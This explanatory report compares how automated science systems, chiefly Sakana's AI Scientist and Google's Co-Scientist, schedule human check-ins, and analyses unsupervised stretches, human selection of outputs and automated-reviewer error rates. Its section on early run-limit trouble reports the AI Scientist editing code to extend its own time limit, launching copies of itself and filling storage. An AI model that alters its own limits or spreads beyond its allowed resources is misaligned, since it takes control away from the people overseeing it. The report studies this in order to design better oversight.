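# How existing automated science systems schedule human check-ins

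## What counts as a human check-in, and how can schedules be compared?

An automated science system is software built on AI models that carries out several steps of research, with or without laboratory robots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a robotic laboratory that King and his colleagues reported in 2009. Adam generated competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. Most newer systems connect large language models, which generate text and computer code, to literature databases, programming tools and sometimes instruments.

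King distinguishes four overlapping classes of system. An AI assistant supports single tasks under close human direction. An agentic system plans and executes a multi-step piece of computational research. A self-driving laboratory selects, performs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. He reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that integrate the whole process, from first hypothesis to revised theory. Software in the last three classes works alone for some length of time, so somebody has to decide when a person checks on it.

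### One pass through the research loop

Suppose a plant scientist asks the system to find out whether a program that recognises leaf diseases can learn from fewer labelled photographs. The system searches the literature for earlier attempts, then hypothesises that the program will improve more if trained on photographs it currently has trouble classifying than on photographs picked at random. It plans 40 experiments, covering two ways of picking photographs and four sizes of collection, with five repetitions of each combination. During execution, it writes the code and trains the program 40 times. It then analyses the results, mainly to check whether the difference between the two methods is larger than the variation among repetitions, and writes a paper. A run is one pass through this whole process, from the goal to the output.

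In a real run, a strange result can send the system from analysis back to a new hypothesis and a new plan. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of several weeks on copper–zinc catalysts in which the plan changed six times. A person who approved the first plan of such a run may not have approved the experiments reported in the paper.

### Kinds of check-in

A check-in is any moment when a person looks at the work and can change, stop or approve it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an "observer" role in which a person can read activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. An observer who never opens the logs has not checked in. A review by a second AI does not count either. Fei and colleagues' system has an AI auditor that inspects the work periodically and after events such as a milestone, a large computing bill or contradictory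 evidence. An audit becomes a human check-in only if the auditor passes the problem to a person.

A person first sets the goal by specifying the research question, scope, constraints and available computing power. These choices guide all later work, but the person cannot catch mistakes at this stage because there is no work yet to inspect.

A person usually approves a plan at an approval point, a fixed place in the workflow where the system waits for a decision. The person sees the intended experiments before they are run. Redirecting comes later, when a person has seen some results and changes the priorities or the goal itself. Fei and colleagues log redirection separately from small corrections to software or hardware settings, which is sensible because changing the research question is a much greater human influence than fixing a crashed job.

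Human selection means choosing which ideas or outputs go forward without editing them. It is easy to overlook because nobody changes the text. If a team generates twenty papers and submits the best one, that paper's quality is partly due to the team having read and rejected the other nineteen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems and found that 16 disclosed how their results were selected.

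Physical maintenance keeps a laboratory running but doesn't involve judging the science. For example, technicians clear clogs, precipitates and contamination, which can make an autonomous platform fail (Fox and Martens, 2026, *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*). Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, account for this work by reporting how long a platform can run with and without help. One of their reactors used an ingredient that degraded within two days, so they give it an unassisted lifetime of two days. With someone preparing a fresh batch every two days, its assisted lifetime was up to one month. The assisted lifetime is the relevant figure for comparing scientific oversight, unless the person who prepares the batches also reads the data.

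In after-the-fact review, a person examines the results once the run has ended. They can still reject the paper or order a new run, but it is too late to recover the computing time or to stop a bad result in the second hour from shaping the ten hours after it.

### Four ways to schedule a check-in

A clock schedule brings a person in at fixed intervals, such as every evening or every Monday. One example is the replacement of the reactor ingredient every two days, where chemistry sets the interval and the purpose is to maintain the equipment. Clock schedules firmly limit how long a system runs unwatched. However, they aren't tied to the progress of the work, so the reviewer may arrive halfway through an experiment, with nothing to judge, or an hour after an important decision.

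Stage schedules tie check-ins to points in the research loop. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into 23 stages and lets the user choose where it stops. Its "Gate-Only" setting requires approval at three points (literature screening, experiment design and final quality review), while "Step-by-Step" requires it at every stage. A person who checks in at the end of a stage has something complete to judge, but the time between check-ins can vary widely because screening papers might take minutes and the experiments a week.

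A system can also stop when it has used up a set budget of money, computing time, experiments or passes through the loop. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) cap the number of passes at five by default in their system's semi-autonomous mode and at twenty in its autonomous mode. Budgets limit waste directly, but they do little against a mistake that uses almost none of the budget, as a wrong assumption in the first hour may.

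The last method is the triggered pause, in which the system stops when a particular event occurs. In semi-autonomous mode, Weidener and colleagues' system pauses when findings contradict each other, when the user's question has several readings, when the possible next steps are incompatible, or when the same evidence supports rival conclusions. It also pauses when more work would add little, and before a large analysis that nobody requested. Liu and colleagues' system instead uses a "SmartPause" function, which estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and calls the researcher when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to her past behaviour, so the system pauses more often at stages where she often overrules it and goes ahead without her at stages where she nearly always agrees.

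Triggered pauses save the most human time if the detector works. A confident mistake raises no uncertainty and so causes no pause, and a trigger on its own sets no maximum on how long the system can go unwatched. That is why the five-pass cap matters in the semi-autonomous mode above: it sits behind the triggers as a backstop. (Strictly speaking a spent budget is an event too, which makes a budget stop a special case of a triggered pause. It deserves separate treatment because people can estimate in advance the latest point at which it will come.)

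### Four facts to compare

Four facts are enough to compare these arrangements across systems: what causes the check-in, what the person sees, what the person can change, and how long the system works between check-ins (the unsupervised stretch).

The information shown at a check-in limits which errors a person can catch. Weidener and colleagues' system shows users the current hypothesis and a list of proposed tasks, while Fei and colleagues give their experts structured summaries. Summaries save time, but someone who reads only the summary will miss any fault in the code that it omits.

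Systems differ just as much in how users can change the work. Weidener and colleagues let the user approve the plan, remove tasks, add datasets or replace the objective. The experts in the copper–zinc run could approve, reject or send written guidance but could not edit files, so the log captures every human influence. The "collaborator" role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives users more control, letting them rewrite the agent's work freely and take over at any point. The same paper raises the problem of "meaningless approvals" from users who have stopped paying attention. A log of approvals cannot rule these out, so the number of check-ins is best treated as an upper limit on how often someone actually scrutinized the work.

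On Monday evening, the plant scientist enters her goal, then reads and approves the plan in the same sitting. The system performs the 40 experiments one after another, at 18 minutes each, and she reads the finished paper. Her run has two check-ins and one unsupervised stretch of 12 hours, or 40 experiments, not counting the time the system spends writing the paper.

Now give the system eight agents that work in parallel at the same speed.

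| Schedule | Check-ins | Longest stretch, in hours | Longest stretch, in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, plan approval and final reading | 2 | 12 | 40 |
| One agent, with an extra reading at hour 6 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Eight agents, same 40 experiments | 2 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Eight agents, working for the full 12 hours | 2 | 12 | 320 |
| Eight agents for 12 hours, with an extra reading at hour 6 | 3 | 6 | 160 |

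The eight agents that finish 40 experiments in an hour and a half are no better supervised than the single agent that takes all night, even though they run for far less time before a person looks. If the code attaches the wrong disease names to the photographs from the start, all 40 experiments have the fault in both cases before anyone can notice. A rule such as "look every three hours" doesn't fix the number of experiments between checks, which would be 10 with one agent and 80 with eight.

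The number of experiments between check-ins is the number of hours times the experiments per hour for each agent times the number of agents working at once. All three factors vary in practice. The copper–zinc run had up to about 16 calculations going in parallel. Volk and Abolhasani report a platform that could take 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but took about 100 with the slower reactions they studied, so an unwatched eight-hour night on it could mean 800 measurements or 9,600. Biology experiments are often much slower. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning over days to months, with tests that are slow, costly and only partly informative, so a week without review may contain a single experiment.

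Schedules still need to report the hours between check-ins, because some harm grows with time regardless of how many experiments run, as when a valve leaks or a stalled job occupies an expensive processor. But those hours depend on the user as well as the machine. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works per turn before it stops. The longest turns became somewhat shorter in early 2026, and Anthropic suggested that this may have been because its user base had doubled and users had moved from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

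Comparing schedules also requires a stated unit of work. Fei and colleagues count 16 human interventions in a run of 13,679 tool calls, where a tool call is a single action such as running a command or opening a file. That averages one intervention per 855 calls, which sounds like almost no supervision. The same run contained 50 main production calculations, or about three per intervention, which sounds like close supervision. Because people tend to cluster their attention around a few decisions, the longest stretch without an intervention is more informative than either average.

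### Why "autonomous" and "human in the loop" do not state a schedule

"Autonomous" usually describes who makes the decisions, not how often people check in. King grades systems from level 0, an ordinary computational tool, to level 5, open-ended science without human intervention. At level 4 the system runs a research programme while people specify "high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points", but those review points could be hourly or yearly. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a five-level scale based on who controls the workflow, carries out the work, has authority to validate results and bears scientific responsibility. It doesn't specify check-in times either. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* includes a level at which the laboratory needs people "only for anomalies". This specifies what triggers a check-in, but the interval depends on how long it takes for an anomaly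 to occur and for the system to recognise it.

Fox and Martens complain that "autonomy" also gets confused with "automation". If a robot does all the pipetting while a scientist chooses each experiment, the work is highly automated but under constant human review. Autonomy levels are also hard to assign consistently. When a second reader classified ten of the systems in Ding and colleagues' sample, the two readers agreed on the level only half the time. The second reader used only abstracts, so some of the disagreement may reflect how little an abstract discloses. The full texts showed that 21 of the 24 systems had at least one point where people gave input, such as a topic, a template or step-by-step approval. Weidener and colleagues describe Sakana's AI Scientist as working without human intervention during execution, but that description doesn't specify what people did before and afterwards.

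"Human in the loop" is no more exact. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) uses the term both for systems that take guidance at every stage and for systems that accept feedback without pausing for it. The same software also often offers several arrangements. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes a system with three modes. In each iteration, scientists review both the new objectives and the analysis in "co-pilot" mode, only the analysis in "semi-pilot" mode, and neither in "autopilot" mode. The system's name therefore isn't enough to identify the check-in schedule, which can differ between runs.

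*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) offers a ratio instead of a label, dividing the number of mandatory human gates in a workflow by the number of consequential decisions. The ratio distinguishes systems that share an autonomy level, although someone has to judge which decisions are consequential. It does not account for how the gates are spaced. For example, a run with 20 consequential decisions and two gates has a ratio of 0.1 wherever the gates are placed. If they are at the first two decisions, the remaining 18 pass without human review. If they are at the seventh and fourteenth, no more than six decisions in a row go unreviewed.

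## Where do people step into Sakana's AI Scientist?

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university partners, takes a topic in machine learning and returns a finished research paper. A 2024 preprint introduced it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) gives the fullest account and describes two versions. One extends a human-written program, and the other starts from a broad theme and writes its own code. Both generate ideas, run experiments, write a paper and pass it to an automated reviewer, a language model prompted to act as a conference referee.

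Neither pipeline has an approval point between the setup and the finished paper. But people did a lot of work outside the pipeline, especially in the test that made the system famous.

### The template-based version

A person first writes a code template, a small working program that trains a known type of model on standard data and plots the result. The person also supplies one or two seed ideas. The system proposes variations on them, searches the literature for up to ten rounds per idea, and discards any idea that looks too close to published work. For each idea it pursues, it plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. When the code crashes, a coding assistant receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment. A timer stops any experiment after two hours.

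Together these limits imply a maximum of 50 hours of experiments per paper. In that worst case, each of the five experiments crashes just before the two-hour limit on its first attempt and first three repairs, then uses the full two hours on the fourth repair. If all five experiments work the first time and use their full two hours, they take 10 hours. These totals come from multiplying the published limits and exclude planning, plotting and writing.

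Most experiments must have finished well within their time limits. According to the run records in the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer edition of the *Nature* paper, each template-based run had to generate 50 new ideas and took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. That is 96 processor-hours, or just under two per idea.

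Twelve hours is the same unsupervised stretch as the plant scientist's overnight run, but much more comes out of it. In one run, on models that generate data by removing noise, the system turned 51 ideas into 37 complete papers. A mistake in the human-written template could affect every one of them. (The reverse also happened: the system once found and fixed an error in a template, a missing output folder.)

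### The template-free version

The newer version needs only a theme, although people can also add datasets and instructions for using them. It drafts research proposals, searching the literature as it goes, and then runs experiments in four stages. First it gets a basic prototype working. Next it tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. It then runs the main experiments, and finally it runs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see which ones matter.

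Within each stage, the system does a tree search. It writes several versions of the experiment, runs them in parallel, and branches from the promising ones. Each version is a node that contains the code, its results and plots, and any error message. A node can run for at most one hour. A model that can read images checks the plots. The system marks a node as buggy if it crashes or produces a misleading plot, so that a later node can try to fix it.

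| Stage | What ends it | Nodes allotted in the workshop test |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | A prototype runs without errors | 21 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Training settles down and the code works on at least two datasets | 12 |
| Main experiments | The computing budget runs out | 12 |
| Ablations | The computing budget runs out | 12 |

At the end of each stage, a language model compares the nodes and picks the one that seeds the next stage. A stage schedule would put a person at these handovers. Without one, everything from the second stage onward builds on code that no one may have read. According to the supplement, the second stage ends when the code beats a baseline on measures that the language model itself defined just after proposing the idea.

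The allotments add up to 57 nodes, so at one hour each the experiments can use at most 57 node-hours. The clock time is shorter because nodes run in parallel. In their preprint on this version, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report that each paper takes from several hours to a maximum of 15, which they describe as a limit they set, whereas the *Nature* text gives "over 15 h". Either way, one unsupervised stretch covers a whole research project. Finishing early doesn't bring in a person either. According to the preprint, if the main experiments finish much faster than planned, the system suggests making them more complex.

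### The workshop test

To test whether papers from the template-free version could pass human peer review, the team submitted three to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative results and accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board all approved the experiment.

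People filtered the system's output at each stage. They kept ideas that fitted the workshop's theme and looked achievable. They then dropped experiments whose code produced errors or did not faithfully test the hypothesis. Finally, they checked the formatting of the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, and excess length. At least three of the researchers read generated papers and checked the code behind them. The supplement gives the number of candidates from which they chose each paper:

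| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Scored 6.33, above the threshold |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 |

The team discarded 158 ideas, 27 experimental attempts and 34 write-ups. The 2025 preprint instead reports roughly twenty ideas in each of two batches. It also describes one manuscript per run of the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with 24 write-ups from eight attempts. The supplement is later and more detailed, but the disagreement shows that human selection is hard to reconstruct afterwards, even for the people who did it.

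The researchers also rewrote the prompt to push the system towards applied fields such as agriculture and public health, and chose several real-world datasets for it, including the one on crop pests. They did not edit the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers. Yamada and colleagues contrast this with two rival systems, Carl and Zochi, whose papers also went to human reviewers. They say people wrote and edited parts of Carl's papers, and steered the experiments and drew the figures for Zochi's.

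The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review any that might be AI-generated. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers told the team that they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for AI-generated papers. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

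### What filtering does to a success rate

Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering doesn't spoil the result, because without it the system would still have produced the same three papers in the same final form, along with many others, at a greater total cost.

The reply is correct about the paper's content. No one edited the code or text, so the accepted paper is evidence that the system can produce a paper of that standard. The 2025 preprint openly states that the aim was to see whether the system could get at least one paper through review, and it leaves the success rate for later work.

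One in three is the acceptance rate for papers that experts had picked from a larger pile, but readers are likely to remember it as an overall success rate, despite the reply. If all 34 discarded write-ups would have failed, the rate per write-up is 1 in 37, or about 3%. The true rate is unknown because none of the 34 went to reviewers.

A made-up example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose each write-up has a 10% chance of passing review, independently of the others. Three write-ups chosen at random would then yield 0.3 acceptances on average. Suppose instead that a perfect judge picks the best of 24, the best of 7 and the best of 6, as in the table. The chance that a pile of *n* write-ups contains at least one that would pass is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 92%, 52% and 47% for the three piles. The expected number of acceptances rises to 1.9 out of three, so the apparent success rate is about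 six times higher even though the system hasn't improved.

Real judges make mistakes, and write-ups of the same idea tend to share flaws, so the actual boost was probably smaller. Still, the observed result of one acceptance is well within the range of 0.3 to 1.9 and is compatible with a system whose typical draft would fail.

Ordinary submissions to the workshop had an average 70% chance of acceptance, so three of them would produce about two acceptances. The selected AI papers did worse, but three papers are too few to establish a difference, since a group that size with 70% odds would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

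The reply's point about cost also understates how much work the selection saved. The three chosen ideas received 30 experimental attempts, or ten each on average. Testing all 161 ideas at that rate would take about 1,610 attempts, more than fifty times as many, and someone would then have to find the good paper among the results. Yamada and colleagues concede in their 2025 preprint that people would still need to make the final selection unless the team sent every paper to peer review, which it did not want to do. Sending them all would only have moved the filtering from the developers to the workshop's volunteer reviewers.

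King argues that evaluations of AI scientists should report autonomy and human intervention separately, because human work can be hidden in the result. The supplement's table provides some of this information. It lets readers see that the pipeline had no approval points, but the experiment around it included three rounds of human selection.

### What the team found when it checked the work

The researchers also reviewed the three papers themselves. They judged that one, the paper the reviewers favoured, met the workshop's standard, and that none was good enough for the main conference.

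The successful paper tested whether a penalty added during training would help a neural network solve arithmetic expressions it hadn't seen before, and reported that it didn't. When the researchers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training set. The program had drawn both sets at random without checking for duplicates. This much overlap undermines the paper's main measurement, because a test set is supposed to measure performance on unfamiliar examples. The paper also credited a 2016 textbook with inventing a type of network that dates from 1997, and didn't make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to.

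The overlap is the most useful finding here for anyone scheduling check-ins, because the paper passed both a human filter that included a code check and peer review despite it. Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews, and neither review mentions the overlap. They asked for a better rationale and for tests on other kinds of network, which are sensible requests from someone reading a manuscript. A person had to inspect how the program generated its data to find the overlap. If that code dated from the first stage, a short check at the first handover could have caught the fault before the remaining 36 nodes ran.

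Yamada and colleagues list other common failures. Duplicated figures, tables wider than the page and missing references are visible in the final paper, but others can be found only by checking the code or logs. The system compares methods unfairly, for instance by giving one a larger network or more computing time. In language modelling, where a program has to predict the next piece of text, its code sometimes leaked the answer into the input, which produced deceptively good scores. The system also invents details. One paper named the wrong processor model, although the system had no way of knowing which processor was used. The same paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement on a measure where lower is better. The team advises against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and suggests treating them as hints for people to follow up.

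### Can the automated reviewer take over?

The automated reviewer would save people time if it could read the 37 write-ups and their code for them. It generates five separate reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues tested it by comparing its decisions on real ICLR submissions with the conference's own. For comparison with human reviewers, they used an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two independent committees judged the same papers.

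The automated reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right. Human reviewers scored 66%. Sakana AI concludes in its announcement that the automated reviewer "matches human performance".

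However, an average can hide false positives, the errors that matter most in a filter. The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that a reviewer would have accepted. It was 45% for the automated reviewer on the older papers and 52% on those from 2025, against 17% for human committees. The automated reviewer makes up for this by turning down fewer of the accepted papers, 17% against 52% for the human committees.

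If 10 out of 100 generated papers deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer, at its 2025 rates, would pass about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones. Someone would still have to read those 55 papers to find the 8 good ones. Human committees would pass about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. The automated reviewer can reduce the number of papers people have to read, but its approval is little evidence of quality when most of the papers are weak, as seems to be the case here.

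The balance between the reviewer's two errors depends partly on its instructions. When the team told it to reject papers if uncertain, its false positive rate fell to 18%, about the human level, but its rate of missed good papers rose to 41%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the team kept the standard prompt. The stricter prompt looks like the better choice for screening papers before a busy person reads them.

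These comparisons are rough because the human and automated figures come from different conferences, and the accepted ICLR papers were polished final copies while the rejected ones were original submissions. The automated reviewer also reads only the text of the finished manuscript, not the code or the experiment logs, so it could not have found the duplicated test examples unless the paper had disclosed them. It produces a score after the work is over, so it does not stop the work at any stage.

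### Early trouble with run limits

The 2024 preprint and the supplement both report that when experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In other runs, it uncontrollably started new copies of itself or filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The software had few barriers between the generated code and the computer running it.

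The episode can be explained without attributing intent to the system, which was tasked with getting an experiment to finish and could edit the program, including its time limit. It matters for scheduling because the two-hour timer is one of the few limits on how long the system runs unsupervised. Such a limit works only if the agent cannot change it, so it has to sit outside the files the agent edits. An attempt to alter it would also be an obvious trigger for a pause, but The AI Scientist had no mechanism for calling a person when that happened.

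### An independent test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the template-based version with OpenAI's GPT-4o to study how to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had expected to start from a prompt but first had to write a template, which took about 15 hours. Providing seed ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results took another 10 hours. Excluding installation, the seven manuscripts took 25 hours of human work, or roughly 3.5 hours each. An undergraduate did most of this work.

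The system worked on twelve ideas, ten of its own and two from the team. It labelled all twelve novel, although several were well-known techniques. Five experiments failed because of coding errors the system could not repair. Of the seven manuscripts from the remaining experiments, four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here".

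A mid-run check-in might have caught the errors in one experiment. The system was meant to test a method at four settings, but its code kept the setting fixed at the first. It also did not run the standard method for comparison. The system's paper then reported that the new method gave better results than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the new method can only save energy. Anyone who compared the first two settings' outputs during the run could have noticed that they were the same. Someone reading only the finished paper would have needed to know the field well enough to suspect the claim.

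The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. In the developers' later tests with GPT-4o, it rejected 88% of the accepted papers. After they switched to a newer model, o4-mini, the reviewer stopped rejecting nearly everything, but it now accepts about half the weak papers.

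The evaluation covers one topic, one small dataset and one template, so its percentages could easily differ elsewhere. But failure was also common in the developers' own runs. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, their best model for this version, three runs on different topics produced 81 complete papers from 154 ideas, about 53%.

### What has changed since

The template-free version removes the job that took most of the human hours in Beel and colleagues' test. Its tree search can pursue several repairs at once, and the image-reading model can catch missing legends and duplicated figures. The driver program that launches experiments now monitors their time limits and lets the generated code read and write files only in a separate folder for each run. Yamada and colleagues still describe the direct barriers around the system as minimal and recommend stricter isolation, with restricted internet access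 and caps on storage and processes.

The underlying models have also improved. Lu and colleagues find that newer models produce papers with higher scores, on average close to the borderline for a workshop. These scores come from the automated reviewer, which is lenient and does not see the code. The newest models in that comparison date from mid-2025, so a run with current ones would probably fail less often than these records suggest, though it is unclear how much less. Better writing could also make the remaining faults harder to spot from the manuscript alone.

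The schedule of check-ins has hardly changed. The code is public, so a user could add a pause for human review at any of the three transitions between experimental stages, but the published driver doesn't pause there. Liu and colleagues built such pauses into AutoResearchClaw, which they benchmarked against the AI Scientist.

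## How does Google's Co-Scientist divide a run between scientists and agents?

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that Google built on its Gemini language models. A scientist gives it a research goal, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggestions for testing them. The original version stops there, so people do all the laboratory work. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, a February 2025 preprint by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, introduced the system. The team published a *Nature* paper in May 2026 and an extension that connects the agents to laboratory equipment in August.

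The agents can work for days without anyone checking on them, but in the original version they produce only text. The most important check-in comes afterwards, when experts decide which hypotheses to test in experiments.

### From a research goal to a ranked list

The scientist writes her goal in ordinary language and can attach background documents. She can also set constraints, such as considering only approved drugs, and say what she values most in a hypothesis. The software converts all this into a plan that the agents use to judge each idea.

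A supervisor agent breaks the plan into tasks and queues them for worker processes that run in parallel. From time to time it counts how many hypotheses still need a review and compares how well new ideas and refined old ones are doing. It uses these figures to decide which agents get more computing power. Co-Scientist can invent one hypothesis while it criticises another and ranks a third, whereas Sakana's AI Scientist moves through its stages in order.

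The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. The reflection agent first reviews them quickly and discards those with obvious faults. In later reviews, it searches for published evidence, or splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them one at a time. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are so that the system can remove duplicates.

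The ranking agent then runs a tournament among the hypotheses using Elo ratings, a method from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. A language model decides each match by comparing two hypotheses and choosing the better one. It simulates a debate of several turns before deciding matches for the leading hypotheses, and uses a single comparison for the weaker ones.

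In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated *A* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) against one rated *B*. After the match, its rating changes by *K* × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how quickly ratings change. Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1400, and *K* is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 0.24. If it wins, its rating rises by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and its opponent's rating falls by the same amount. If it loses, its rating falls by only about 8 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

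Comparing every pair of 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 matches, so the tournament's ranking agent selects which matches to run. It favours pairs of similar hypotheses, and hypotheses that are new or highly rated. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses. It adds each revision to the tournament as a new entry and keeps the original, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.

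A meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. At the end of the run, it writes the research overview that the scientist reads. *Co-Scientist* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of the version in *Nature*, adds that most of the computation now goes into verifying hypotheses against literature and data.

### How far can a scientist trust the ranking?

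An Elo rating is relative, so a pool of 100 bad hypotheses still has a winner. A gap of 200 points means the AI judge should prefer the higher-rated idea about 76% of the time, not that the idea has a 76% chance of being true.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This supports using the ratings to decide what to read first. It is weaker evidence that the ratings work for new hypotheses, because a language model may have learned the facts behind an exam question during training, while the experiments that would test a new hypothesis haven't been done yet.

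The team also asked biomedical experts to judge the system's output on 11 research goals. The experts gave it an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, and on average preferred it to that of the other models compared. These scores are respectable for a list of suggestions, but a person would still have many to reject.

The final ranking can also hide good ideas. A scientist who reads only the top ten hypotheses can reject the bad ones but will never see a good one ranked 200th. If the language models that generate, review and judge the ideas share a blind spot, running more matches won't remove it.

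### Does the system wait for the scientist?

The preprint describes four ways scientists can step in. They can change the goal after seeing some of the hypotheses, or write their own reviews of the hypotheses, which the agents use to improve them. They can enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, where the system may combine them with its own. They can also direct the agents towards a line of research, for example by giving them papers to concentrate on.

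All four are optional. Gottweis and colleagues describe no approval point at which the agents must wait for an answer, so the number of check-ins depends on how often the scientist chooses to look. Nor does her own hypothesis get special treatment in the tournament, where the same AI judge ranks it against the others. (She remains free to test it whatever its rating.)

The preprint gives its clearest run length for the antimicrobial resistance study, in which the system took two days to produce its hypotheses. If the plant scientist started a run of that length on Monday evening, then read the leading ideas and added a constraint on Tuesday evening, the system would run unsupervised for at most 24 hours at a time. If she were busy on Tuesday, it would run unsupervised for 48 hours, since nothing in the workflow would force a pause.

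The work has no obvious stopping point either. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing power on them. Since the ratings come from the system's own judge, a user can't tell from them when extra computation has stopped producing better science.

Software can block some requests without human review. Google DeepMind developed classifiers that flag unethical research goals and make unsafe information less likely to appear in the output.

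### What can a company see in its logs?

Google offers Co-Scientist to companies through its Gemini Enterprise service. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* explains how an organisation can monitor its runs. The service writes one log entry per run, and only when the run finishes successfully. The entry identifies the user and gives the run's starting time, duration and token count. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, so their number is a rough measure of computing work.

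An administrator has to turn this logging on first, and earlier runs don't appear. A run that fails leaves no completion entry. The documentation describes dashboards and alerts, but they draw on these same entries, so an organisation couldn't use them to stop a run in progress. An alert about an unusually long run, for example, would arrive after the run had ended.

The entries are better suited to tracking costs, one of the uses Google Cloud suggests, but they would also help anyone studying check-in schedules. The duration of a run is an upper limit on any unsupervised stretch within it, and a company with a few hundred entries would know how long its runs usually last. To measure the stretches themselves, the company would also need the time of each human review or change of goal, which those fields don't include.

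### Who chose what went to the laboratory?

Gottweis and colleagues tried the system on three biomedical problems. People had a different role in each.

| Problem | What the system offered | What people took forward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first round | 30 candidate drugs | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia, second round | A ranked list | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
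| Liver fibrosis | 15 hypotheses | 3 hypotheses, each with a target for drugs | Drugs against 2 of the 3 targets reduced signs of scarring |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Ranked hypotheses | The top-ranked one, for comparison with earlier experiments | It matched an unpublished finding |

In the leukaemia study, the team used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts chose five of the system's 30 suggestions, and the team tested them on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. A second round, aimed at less familiar candidates, produced KIRA6, an experimental compound that blocks an enzyme cells use to cope with stress. Success in laboratory tests is an early result, since many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

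The five drug tests also can't show how good the full list of 30 was. Three drugs worked, two failed and 25 were never tested, so anywhere from 3 to 28 of the 30 (10% to 93%) might have worked. Experts chose which drugs to test, and that choice affects the success rate just as it did with Sakana's workshop papers. It is easier to defend here, though, because Co-Scientist is meant to give experts a list to choose from, and testing everything on it would waste laboratory time.

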